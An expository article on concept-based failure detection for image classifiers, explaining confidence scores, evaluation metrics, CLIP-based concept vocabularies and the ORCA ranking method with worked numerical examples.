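# Concept-based failure detection for image classifiers

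## What it means to detect a wrong prediction

Concept-based failure detection is a family of methods for judging, one image at a time and without the true label, whether an image classifier's prediction is likely to be wrong. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. The methods use concepts as evidence, meaning visual attributes that a person can name and look for, such as "four wheels" or "humps on back". If the attributes that a model finds in the image fit the predicted class badly, the system flags the prediction, and the attributes give a person some idea of what went wrong. Researchers built the approach from two older lines of work, one on confidence scores for classifiers and one on models that compare images with free text.

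*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) describes a picture of a ship near a road that a standard classifier labels "automobile" with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the mistake to a spurious correlation, since a road tends to appear with cars in training images but is not part of what makes something a car. A detector should withhold the label and pass the picture to a person. It does not need to identify the object as a ship. This error is hard to detect because the usual evidence of error is low confidence, and here the confidence is high.

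### From class scores to a decision

For an image $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes one real number per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_c$. If three classes have logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

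A failure detector adds a confidence score $g(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. The system accepts the prediction if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise, without changing the prediction itself. Research in this area is mostly about the choice of $g$, since the right threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless check, which varies by application.

In theory, there is a best possible $g$. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that an ideal detector flags an image when the odds of error, $Pe(x)/(1-Pe(x))$, exceed a threshold, where $Pe(x)$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong given the image. Every practical score is a substitute for $Pe(x)$, because nobody can compute it without the true class probabilities or, in general, learn it from training samples.

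The simplest stand-in is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$g_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c$$

On the example above it is 0.70. The classifier's probabilities are not true for every image. If they were, $1 - g_{\text{MSP}}(x)$ would equal $Pe(x)$ and no other score could beat MSP. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which established MSP as the standard baseline, reports that the average top probability on wrong predictions was 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, and 86% on handwritten digits. When the digit classifier was given random noise, its average top probability was 91%. The paper attributes these high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax, which can turn a small increase in one logit into a large change in the probabilities.

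They also found, however, that right predictions tend to score even higher. A top probability of 80% is misleading as an estimate of the chance of being right, but it can be informative when compared with the 99% that the same classifier gives to easier images. Detection only requires that wrong predictions tend to score lower than right ones. This is probably why MSP has lasted so well. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes it as a baseline that is not trivial to surpass.

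MSP takes no account of how the remaining probability is spread. Entropy does:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. The maximum for three classes is about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so a detector uses $-H(x)$ as its score. An image with probabilities 0.70, 0.30 and 0 also has an MSP of 0.70, but its entropy is only 0.61 nats, so the entropy score ranks it as safer than the first image. That ranking is debatable, because one strong rival class may be more worrying than two weak ones. In practice, the choice between MSP and entropy seems to matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which ranks images exactly as negative entropy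 does, and its results were close to those of MSP.

The score that Granese and colleagues propose, DOCTOR, also uses the whole distribution, through the sum of squares:

$$s(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c^2, \qquad \text{flag if } \frac{1 - s(x)}{s(x)} > \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the threshold, and $1 - s(x)$ is the chance of error if one drew the label at random from the classifier's probabilities and those probabilities were true. In the running example, $s$ is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the ratio is 0.46/0.54, or about 0.85. A second version of DOCTOR replaces $s$ with the top probability, and in exact arithmetic it ranks images just as MSP does.

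Two further scores come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the task is to spot inputs that differ in kind from the training data. They turn up as baselines in nearly every comparison, so it is worth knowing what they compute. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

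where $T$, the temperature, is a constant that is usually 1. A detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score, so large logits mean high confidence. The difference from softmax is easiest to see by adding 5 to every logit in the running example. The probabilities do not move at all, and neither does any score built on them, but $-E(x)$ goes from 2.30 to 7.30. Liu and colleagues express the same point as an identity: at $T = 1$, the logarithm of MSP equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit, so MSP cancels out the overall size of the logits. They show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house-number image from another dataset, both run through a CIFAR-10 classifier. The top probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, the negative energies 11.19 and 7.11.

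The energy score helps detect unusual images but can be misleading for detecting wrong labels. If a classifier has two classes and both logits are 10, each class has a probability of 50%, yet the negative energy $-E(x)$ is 10.7. Logits of 5 and 0 give a top probability above 99% but a negative energy of only 5.0, so the energy score ranks the 50% prediction above the 99% one. Granese and colleagues make the general point that methods for OOD detection do not necessarily predict misclassification well.

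ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but divides the logits by a temperature first:

$$g_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(\tilde{x})/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

$S(x;T)$ is the temperature-scaled top probability of the original image. The second formula shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability, because such shifts have been observed to raise it more for familiar images than for foreign ones. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution. In the running example, the top probability falls from 0.70 at $T = 1$ to 0.52 at $T = 2$ and to 0.334, just above one third, at $T = 1000$. The score still ranks images at $T = 1000$, but it does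 so roughly by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit.

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and nudge on held-out OOD images and often used $T = 1000$. Granese and colleagues found that ODIN detected misclassifications better at low temperatures, and ran it at $T = 1.3$ with no nudge. Nguyen and colleagues ran it at $T = 1000$, also with no nudge. Two papers that list ODIN as a baseline may therefore use rather different scores.

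### Measuring a detector

To evaluate a score, a researcher runs the classifier on labelled test images, sorts the predictions into right and wrong, and checks how well the score separates the two groups. Suppose four right predictions score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones score 0.85 and 0.50.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the four right predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives 8 pairs. The right predictions at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than both wrong ones, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 score higher than only the wrong one at 0.50. The right prediction therefore scores higher in 6 of the 8 pairs, which is an AUROC of 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

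A working system has to pick a threshold, though, and the same six predictions then look like this:

| Threshold | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of wrong predictions the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones. Lower is better. With only four right predictions, the system has to accept all four to reach at least 95%. That puts the threshold at 0.60, where it also accepts half the wrong predictions. Confident mistakes such as the ship's raise FPR95, and real values are often worse than the one in this toy example. For CLIP, the vision-language model explained below, Nguyen and colleagues report about 73% with MSP on the thousand-class ImageNet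 benchmark.

The meaning of FPR95 varies between papers. In OOD research, "positive" means an image from the training distribution, so FPR95 counts out-of-distribution images rather than wrong predictions. Granese and colleagues report another figure, the share of right predictions that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of the wrong ones. On the toy set this is also one half, because rejecting the wrong prediction at 0.85 requires rejecting the right ones at 0.80 and 0.60. In general the two numbers differ, so a reader cannot compare them across papers.

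Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common errors are, which matters in practice. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of 10,000 images, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% flags 250 of the 500 errors, along with 475 of the 9,500 correct predictions. About two in three flags are false alarms, and the error rate among accepted predictions falls from 5% to 2.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised the same concern and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. On CIFAR-10, with an error rate close to 5%, MSP reached an AUROC of 93% but only 43% on this second measure (a random detector would get 5%).

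The classifier's accuracy can also distort a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an inaccurate classifier may make mistakes that are easy to detect, inflating its detector's AUROC. They therefore report accuracy alongside the detection measures.

### Calibration, OOD detection and selective classification

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A classifier that gave every image a confidence of 0.9 and was right on 90% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 50% because the score would not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on classifiers that abstain, Rabanser (2025) likewise concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

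OOD detection tests whether an image comes from the classifier's training distribution, regardless of whether the predicted label is correct. The ship by the road belongs to a class that the classifier covers, so an OOD detector is right to accept the image even though the label is wrong. A classifier trained on photographs may correctly label a drawing of a car, which is OOD, and a failure detector should then accept the label.

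Selective classification uses the same accept-or-flag rule, with "abstain" in place of "flag", but judges the classifier and the score together, so a better classifier would improve the result even if the score were no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li et al., 2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs on which the system makes a prediction and risk as the average loss on those inputs, which for classification is the error rate. On the toy set, a threshold of 0.60 gives a coverage of 5/6 and a risk of 1/5.

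### Comparing an image with a text

All the scores so far are computed from the class logits. If the image of the ship gives "automobile" a logit far above the rest, the logits contain little evidence of the error for any formula to use. Concept-based detectors need another measurement of the image, and most get it from CLIP, a model trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

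CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector $u$, the other turns a text into a vector $v$ of the same length, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, raised the similarity of every true pair, and lowered that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs in the batch. An image of a camel and a sentence about a camel therefore end up close together, even though no one defined a "camel" class.

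This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification without training on the specific task. For each class, the user writes a short text, typically "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in. CLIP computes the similarity between the image and each text, multiplies it by a constant, and applies the softmax. It predicts the class whose text is most similar to the image. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images.

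The constant has a large effect on confidence, so a high MSP from CLIP can rest on a small difference in similarity. Radford and colleagues learned the constant during training and capped it at 100; Nguyen and colleagues use 100. Suppose there are only two classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.28 to one class text and 0.25 to the other. Multiplying by 100 turns the gap into 3, and the softmax returns about 95% and 5%. Without the constant, it would return about 51% and 49%.

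What matters most for failure detection is that the text can be anything. The word "camel" has no special standing in CLIP, and "humps on back" or "shaggy coat" goes through the same text network and gets a similarity of its own. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, used this to classify images by description. They score a class $c$ by the average match between the image and a set $D(c)$ of short descriptions:

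$$s(c, x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|} \sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d, x)$$

where $\phi(d, x)$ measures how well description $d$ fits image $x$ and comes from CLIP's similarity. In one of their examples CLIP, going by class names, labels an airliner "albatross". The descriptions disagree with that label: little in the image matches the features of a bird, and a good deal matches those of an aeroplane. Menon and Vondrick were after better accuracy, and got it (from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet with one version of CLIP), but a disagreement of this kind is just what a failure detector can use.

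Their texts contain the class name as well as the attribute, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", because many attributes only make sense relative to a class. A long tail on a mouse, for example, is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. A high similarity may then be due more to "lion" than to the fur, in which case the attribute gives a failure detector little evidence independent of the class name. Including the name also doesn't ensure that the best-matching images show that class. Two of the ten best matches for the lion text were images of Chow Chows, a breed of dog.

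Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea to failure detection with ORCA, a method that scores a prediction by which concepts rank highest. For the ship by the road, the automobile concepts "road vehicle" and "four wheels" matched strongly, but so did "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to the class truck, and this mixture lowered the confidence. The method caught the error because the wrong concepts belonged to two different classes, even though CLIP hadn't recognised anything ship-like. If they had all belonged to "automobile", the prediction would have passed. Concepts offer more chances to detect an error, but they come from the same model that can mistake the scene. Radford and colleagues list counting objects among CLIP's weaknesses, so it may match a concept like "four wheels" unreliably.

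A similarity score also means little on its own. Sarkar and colleagues measured CLIP's similarity between images and their correct labels on UCF-101, a collection of human actions, and found that it varied widely within some classes and much less within others. They conclude that such scores are good for relative judgements, such as which of several texts fits an image best, but poor for absolute ones, such as whether a given text fits at all. For example, a score of 0.25 for "humps on back" is evidence of humps in the picture only when compared with the scores for other texts. A detector's result for an image therefore depends on which concepts are on its list.

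## Choosing the concepts

Some datasets come with a concept vocabulary. RIVAL10 is a set of 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and its annotators marked every image for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "wings" and "hairy". *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses these marks to list the relevant attributes for each class. Its detector needs only these lists, so an expert could also write them directly, which is easy for ten classes but much harder for a thousand.

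The usual alternative is to ask a language model. For CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten land-use classes, Nguyen and colleagues used several prompts to ask GPT-3.5 for distinctive visual concepts of each class. They then picked by hand the ten concepts per class that best distinguished the classes. For datasets with more classes, they took candidates from a collection of up to 500 per class that Yang and colleagues had published with *Language in a Bottle*, a classifier that bases its predictions on concepts.

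A language model that gets only the class name can produce odd candidates. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-3: "a sour and spicy smell", which no image can show, both "steamed" and "fried" for the same dish, and "webbed feet" for Peking duck in a food dataset. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) warns that invalid concepts can remain after filtering.

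### What makes a concept useful

A useful concept is visible in the image, separates its class from the classes people or models confuse it with, and is something the vision-language model can recognise. The smell fails on visibility. Separation and recognition are harder to judge, and the lists that Hu and colleagues used for RIVAL10 show why. Six of the ten are:

| Class | Relevant attributes |
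|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned |
| Frog | wet |

Whether a concept helps detect errors depends on which mistakes the classifier tends to make. For example, "wings" is on the concept lists for both bird and plane. If the classifier labels a bird "plane", a strong match for "wings" gives no reason to doubt the label, and the detector has to rely on "beak" or "patterned". But if the classifier labels the bird "truck", the same match is good evidence that the label is wrong.

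The frog list is weaker because it contains only "wet". A ship labelled "frog" matches the whole list as long as there is water in view. This confusion is plausible, since Hu and colleagues show a ship photograph that their classifier got wrong and whose internal representation came out as "frog" when translated into CLIP's space. A detector can still catch such a mistake if the image also matches "metallic" or "rectangular", which frogs lack. "Wet" is also hard to see directly. One usually infers it from a shine or nearby water, and a frog on a dry leaf may show neither. Adding a concept such as "bulging eyes" would help.

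A truck seen from the front is harder still. The truck list includes every attribute on the car list, so only "text", "long" and "tall" separate the two. The front view hides the truck's length. Hu and colleagues found that comparisons involving "text" often failed even on trucks that the classifier had labelled correctly, so "text" is of little use. "Tall" is hard to judge without something nearby for scale. If the classifier calls this truck a car, the image fits the car list well and the detector will probably accept the label. The truck list needs a few attributes that cars lack and that are visible from several angles.

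Concepts can also be too coarse to distinguish the classes. Roth and colleagues found that adding GPT-3's descriptions to class names lowered CLIP's accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, from 58.5% to 57.1%. They suspect that closely related cars, such as two BMWs, received much the same generic description.

A concept that is right in general may be wrong for a particular set of images. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of strawberries. A language model describes them as red, but in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, they are colourless. A detector that uses "red" as a concept for strawberries would tend to flag the label even when it is correct.

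### Filtering the candidates with images

Checking candidates against real images is therefore worthwhile. For the larger datasets, Nguyen and colleagues computed the average similarity between each candidate and the images of its class, and kept the candidates with the highest averages. They describe their method as needing no training, and it changes no network weights, but this step uses labels to identify the images in each class. Plain zero-shot CLIP with MSP uses no labels, so the concept method has an advantage on those datasets that is unrelated to its score. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether the images came from the training or the test split. The advantage would be larger if they were test images.

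Average similarity has another weakness, which is that it ignores the other classes. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, select for separation instead. For each image, CLIP first makes a shortlist $A$ of likely classes from the class names alone, usually three. Let $S(a,d)$ be the average similarity between description $d$ and a few labelled images of class $a$. The method then looks for descriptions with a large margin over the other classes on the shortlist:

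$$m_a(d) = \frac{1}{|A|-1} \sum_{a' \in A,\; a' \neq a} \big( S(a,d) - S(a',d) \big)$$

Ma and colleagues' method keeps only positive differences and takes the top few descriptions for each class. Suppose the shortlist is albatross and penguin. "Is a seabird" has an average similarity of 0.27 with both, while "sailing through the air" has 0.25 with albatrosses and 0.20 with penguins. Ranking by average similarity would put "is a seabird" first for the albatross, but this method would choose "sailing through the air" because its difference is 0.05 and the difference for "is a seabird" is zero. This seems better suited to failure detection, which depends on whether the predicted class fits better than its nearest rivals.

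Selecting concepts does not require many labelled images. On CUB, a set of bird photographs covering 200 species, Ma and colleagues reached 54.0% accuracy with 5 images per class for selection and 55.8% with 20. A builder with no labels has fewer options. One is to measure how well descriptions align with visual features and with CLIP's training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that such measures often track intuitive concept quality. Another is to compare the average attribute scores of two image collections, as Gare and colleagues did. They found that scores for "colorless" and "gray" were higher on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, while scores for colours were lower. A builder could run this comparison on unlabelled images from the place of use and drop the concepts that no longer apply.

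Using more concepts per class improved Nguyen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, but a long list is hard for a person to read. They used 10 per class for CIFAR-10 and the satellite datasets, 20 for CIFAR-100 and 25 for ImageNet, or 25,000 texts across its thousand classes. Ma and colleagues kept as few as five per class, and they mention an earlier method that used up to 1,842. Debole and colleagues suspect that with enough concepts, a classifier can recover the label even when the concepts correspond to nothing meaningful.

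### Does the meaning of the words matter?

Choosing descriptions carefully may not help if CLIP makes little use of their meaning. Roth and colleagues tested this by taking Menon and Vondrick's averaging method and replacing the descriptions with random words or characters, while keeping the class name in every text. For "waffle", the original text mentioned a round shape, and theirs had nonsense such as "foot loud" instead. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% for plain class names, 58.56% for GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% for nonsense. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions scored higher than nonsense, by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

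They attribute the improvement mostly to averaging. Each text is a slightly altered copy of the class name, and the mean of many such copies represents the class more reliably than a single copy. To check this, they scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average, which should also have helped if individual descriptions carried much evidence. Accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for plain class names.

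Swapping whole lists of descriptions between classes also lowered average accuracy over the eight datasets, to 55.03%, so CLIP does respond to the words, at least when they are wrong. The losses were very uneven. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6% on EuroSAT and from 63.1% to 59.6% on ImageNet. On CUB, where the task is to tell bird species apart and one would expect details of plumage and bill to matter most, accuracy stayed at 52.5% even with descriptions of the wrong species.

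The real descriptions changed more of CLIP's predictions than the nonsense did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, even on datasets where the nonsense was more accurate overall. They therefore did not act exactly like noise. Two sets of descriptions can give equal accuracy but quite different errors, which matters for error detection.

Ma and colleagues replied that the meaning of the descriptions does help if they are selected well. In their test, only one text per class contained the class name, so the other texts could not act as altered copies of it. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 43.3% to 49.9% on EuroSAT when five selected descriptions per class replaced the language model's own choice. They used the best-performing weight for the class name in each case, so all of these figures are probably slightly too high.

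They then gave the class name no weight in the final score. On ImageNet, the language model's choices reached 11.7% and the selected descriptions 50.1%. However, the class names had already produced the shortlist of three, and a random pick from three classes would be correct up to a third of the time, so the descriptions added less than the second figure suggests. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.08%, about the same as guessing among a thousand classes, so that comparison evidently did not use the shortlist.

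Gare and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test, without a shortlist, on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. With Menon and Vondrick's descriptions, accuracy on ImageNet was 59.5% when each text included the class name and 15.5% when it didn't. Using labelled images to choose the top five descriptions per class from the same pool raised accuracy without class names to 19.4%. A larger pool of general attributes raised it to 23.8%, and using that whole pool with a weight for each attribute raised it to 45.5%. Gare and colleagues mainly credit the selection, but the choice of pool seems at least as important, because the full pool of language-model descriptions with the same kind of weights gave only 18.1%.

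These results show that attributes carry some information of their own, since 15.5% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but not that the information comes from the meaning of the words. Even random texts can be useful when labelled images guide the selection. Ma and colleagues applied their selection method to a random pool and reached 66.1% on a dataset of flowers, against 66.4% for real descriptions and 62.8% for plain CLIP. On EuroSAT the random pool gave no benefit. Gare and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the similarities between images and random strings, and it reached 65.4% on ImageNet, compared with 71.1% for real attributes. This gap of about six points is meaningful, but much smaller than the word lists alone would suggest. Random texts can work because any fixed set of texts gives a set of directions in CLIP's space, and a method with access to labels can find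 the directions that happen to separate the classes.

Concept texts for failure detection should leave out the class name. Gare and colleagues point out that a shared name makes all of a class's attribute scores rise and fall together, so if CLIP mistakes a ship for a car, the scores for ten texts containing "car" would mostly reflect that one mistake. A near-synonym such as "road vehicle", one of the automobile concepts in Nguyen and colleagues' ship example, could have the same effect.

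With 25 concepts per class, Nguyen and colleagues' method labels about 63% of ImageNet images correctly, well above the 45.5% that Gare and colleagues reached by averaging attribute scores without class names. Nguyen and colleagues used other versions of CLIP and candidates written for each class, which may explain part of the gap. Class names or near-synonyms in the concept texts would also explain it. Their examples are bare phrases such as "humps on back", but the paper reports no test that would settle the matter.

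The experiments with random words measured classification accuracy, so they don't show whether meaning helps to detect errors. Meaning could well help more with detection than with classification. A detector only needs the concepts to disagree with the predicted label when that label is wrong, which could happen even if the concepts were poor at identifying the right class. Random words might also make a decent detector, because a prediction that stays the same under thirty altered wordings is plausibly more likely to be right than one that changes.

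Nguyen and colleagues did not run the obvious experiments, which are to replace their method's concepts with random words and to swap the concept lists between classes. Their closest control averages many standard templates, such as different ways of saying "a photo of a camel". On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, it reached an AUROC of 79.7%, against 80.8% when they averaged concepts. The difference of about one point is an upper limit on what meaning contributed in that comparison only if averaging random words would work as well as averaging templates, which nobody has checked. The evidence is somewhat better for DECIDER, a detector for ordinary classifiers, because its designers tested it with damaged attribute lists.

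### How well models recognise single attributes

Even a well-chosen concept is no use if the model cannot find it in the image. Debole and colleagues compared the answers of three vision-language models with human annotations, one attribute at a time. Besides CLIP, they tested Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around things that match a text, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Precision is the share of attributes marked as present that really are present, and recall is the share of present attributes that the model finds. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over attributes:

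| Model | CUB (birds, 112 attributes) | CelebA (faces, 39 attributes) | Shapes3D (rendered objects, 42 attributes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

CLIP, the model that most concept-based detectors use, was wrong about nearly half of the bird attributes it marked as present. The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising because the attributes there are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models have learned these attributes but that the computer-generated images are too unlike their training data. If so, even a simple attribute may be hard to recognise in an unusual kind of image, such as a medical scan. No model was best on all three datasets, so it makes sense to test a model on the actual attributes and images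 before relying on it.

These figures may make CLIP look worse than it is for failure detection. Yes-or-no answers require an absolute cut-off on similarity, which a detector that ranks concepts doesn't need. But it still has to compare scores for different concepts, such as "four wheels" and "cargo area", and a text that matches almost every image fairly well would rank high whether or not the image had the attribute. The three models are also old. Debole and colleagues thought larger ones might annotate better, though they would need more computation.

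Part of CLIP's difficulty seems to be that it responds more to the object as a whole than to its details. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP's similarity is clearly more sensitive to changes in the label than to changes in descriptions such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes".

Colour is a different problem, because CLIP may rely on it too much. Gare and colleagues collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 81.0% on ordinary pictures to 51.3% on these. It tended to mistake a yellow aubergine for something that is usually yellow, such as a lemon. CLIP has recognised the colour correctly in this case, so a detector that lists "yellow" as a concept for lemons would count it as evidence for the wrong label. Evidence against that label would have to come from shape or texture.

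Human annotation of part of a dataset can repair some of this. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a method in which experts mark the concepts in a small share of the images. A statistical model then estimates the concepts in other images from their positions in the vision-language model's embedding space. The method predicted concepts more accurately than methods that relied on the vision-language model alone, and its accuracy kept rising as experts marked more images. It was built for classifiers that predict labels from concepts, but a failure detector could use the same estimates in place of raw similarities.

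## Scoring a prediction by which concepts rank highest

CLIP can use a concept vocabulary to label an image and score that label at the same time. Menon and Vondrick's method averages the image's similarity to each class's concepts. Nguyen and colleagues call this method DescCLIP and use it as a baseline for failure detection. Their own method, ORCA (Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation), ranks the concepts of all classes together and uses only the highest-ranked ones.

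Both methods start from the same $C \times K$ scores, where $C$ is the number of classes and $K$ is the number of concepts per class. The score $s_{c,k}$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between the image and the $k$-th concept of class $c$.

### Averaging the concepts of each class

DescCLIP takes the mean for each class and predicts the class with the highest mean. Its confidence score is simply MSP with class means in place of the usual logits, and one could use DOCTOR or ODIN instead. Suppose there are three classes with four concepts each, and an image of a ship gives these values (invented for illustration):

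| Class | Similarities of its four concepts, times 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 28.5, 28.0, 27.0, 26.5 | 27.50 |
| Ship | 29.0, 24.0, 23.5, 23.5 | 25.00 |
| Truck | 27.5, 24.0, 24.0, 23.5 | 24.75 |

DescCLIP labels the image "car" with 87% confidence. The image best matches a ship concept, but averaging the scores obscures this because the other three ship concepts match poorly.

Averaging makes sense because a photograph rarely shows everything on the list. Menon and Vondrick chose a sum so that a class could still score highest with some of its descriptions missing from the image, and they divided by the number of descriptions so that classes could have lists of different lengths. They also report that the mean is more accurate than the single best match, 61.3% against 60.0% on ImageNet with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Their best-match figures for all four versions of CLIP are identical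 to the ones they give elsewhere for WordNet dictionary definitions, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. However, experiments by Roth and colleagues also support averaging.

### Ranking the concepts of all classes

ORCA uses only the order of the similarities, not their sizes. Nguyen and colleagues reason that if CLIP recognises a camel, the camel concepts should fill the top $K$ places among all $C \times K$ concepts. Concepts from several classes in those places suggest a mistake.

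The baseline version, ORCA-B, counts. Let $A_{\text{top-}K}$ be the $K$ concepts with the highest similarities and $A_c$ the concepts of class $c$. The prediction is the class with the most concepts in the top $K$, and the score is its share of the places:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c |A_{\text{top-}K} \cap A_c|, \qquad g(x) = \frac{|A_{\text{top-}K} \cap A_{\hat{c}}|}{K}$$

For the image in the table, the top four concepts belong to ship, car, car and truck, in that order. ORCA-B predicts "car" with a score of 2/4, or 0.50.

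The rank-aware version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to the higher places. The place $i$ gets a rank value $r_i = K + 1 - i$, so the first place has the value $K$ and the last has 1. The weights are the logarithms of these values plus one, scaled to add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{\log(1 + r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log(1 + r_j)}$$

Each class then collects the weights of the places its concepts occupy. The class with the largest total is the prediction, and that total is the score:

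$$g(x) = \max_c \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}(a_i \in A_c)\, w_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the concept in place $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $K = 4$, the logarithms are those of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and their sum is the logarithm of 120. The weights come to 0.336, 0.290, 0.229 and 0.145. All four of the following orders lead to the prediction "car":

| Classes of the top four concepts, in order | ORCA-B score | ORCA-R score |
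|---|---|---|
| car, car, car, car | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| car, car, ship, truck | 0.50 | 0.626 |
| ship, car, car, truck | 0.50 | 0.519 |
| ship, truck, car, car | 0.50 | 0.374 |

ORCA-B does not distinguish between the last three. ORCA-R ranks them, and its order seems sensible, since a label is more doubtful when concepts of two other classes fit the image better than any of the label's own concepts.

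The logarithm keeps the weights fairly even. The first place counts 2.3 times as much as the last when $K$ is 4, 3.5 times when it is 10 and 4.7 times when it is 25, and most of the decline comes near the bottom. With the 25 concepts per class used for ImageNet, the weight falls from 0.053 to 0.043 over the first thirteen places, so ORCA-R and ORCA-B probably behave much alike on that dataset. They can still give different labels. With $K = 10$, a class holding the first three places scores higher than one holding the last four under ORCA-R, but lower under ORCA-B.

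ORCA-B may also give many correct predictions a score of 0.50, so its 0.50 for this image is little evidence that it detects failures better than DescCLIP, which gave 87%. The same applies to any single image that ORCA scores lower than MSP does.

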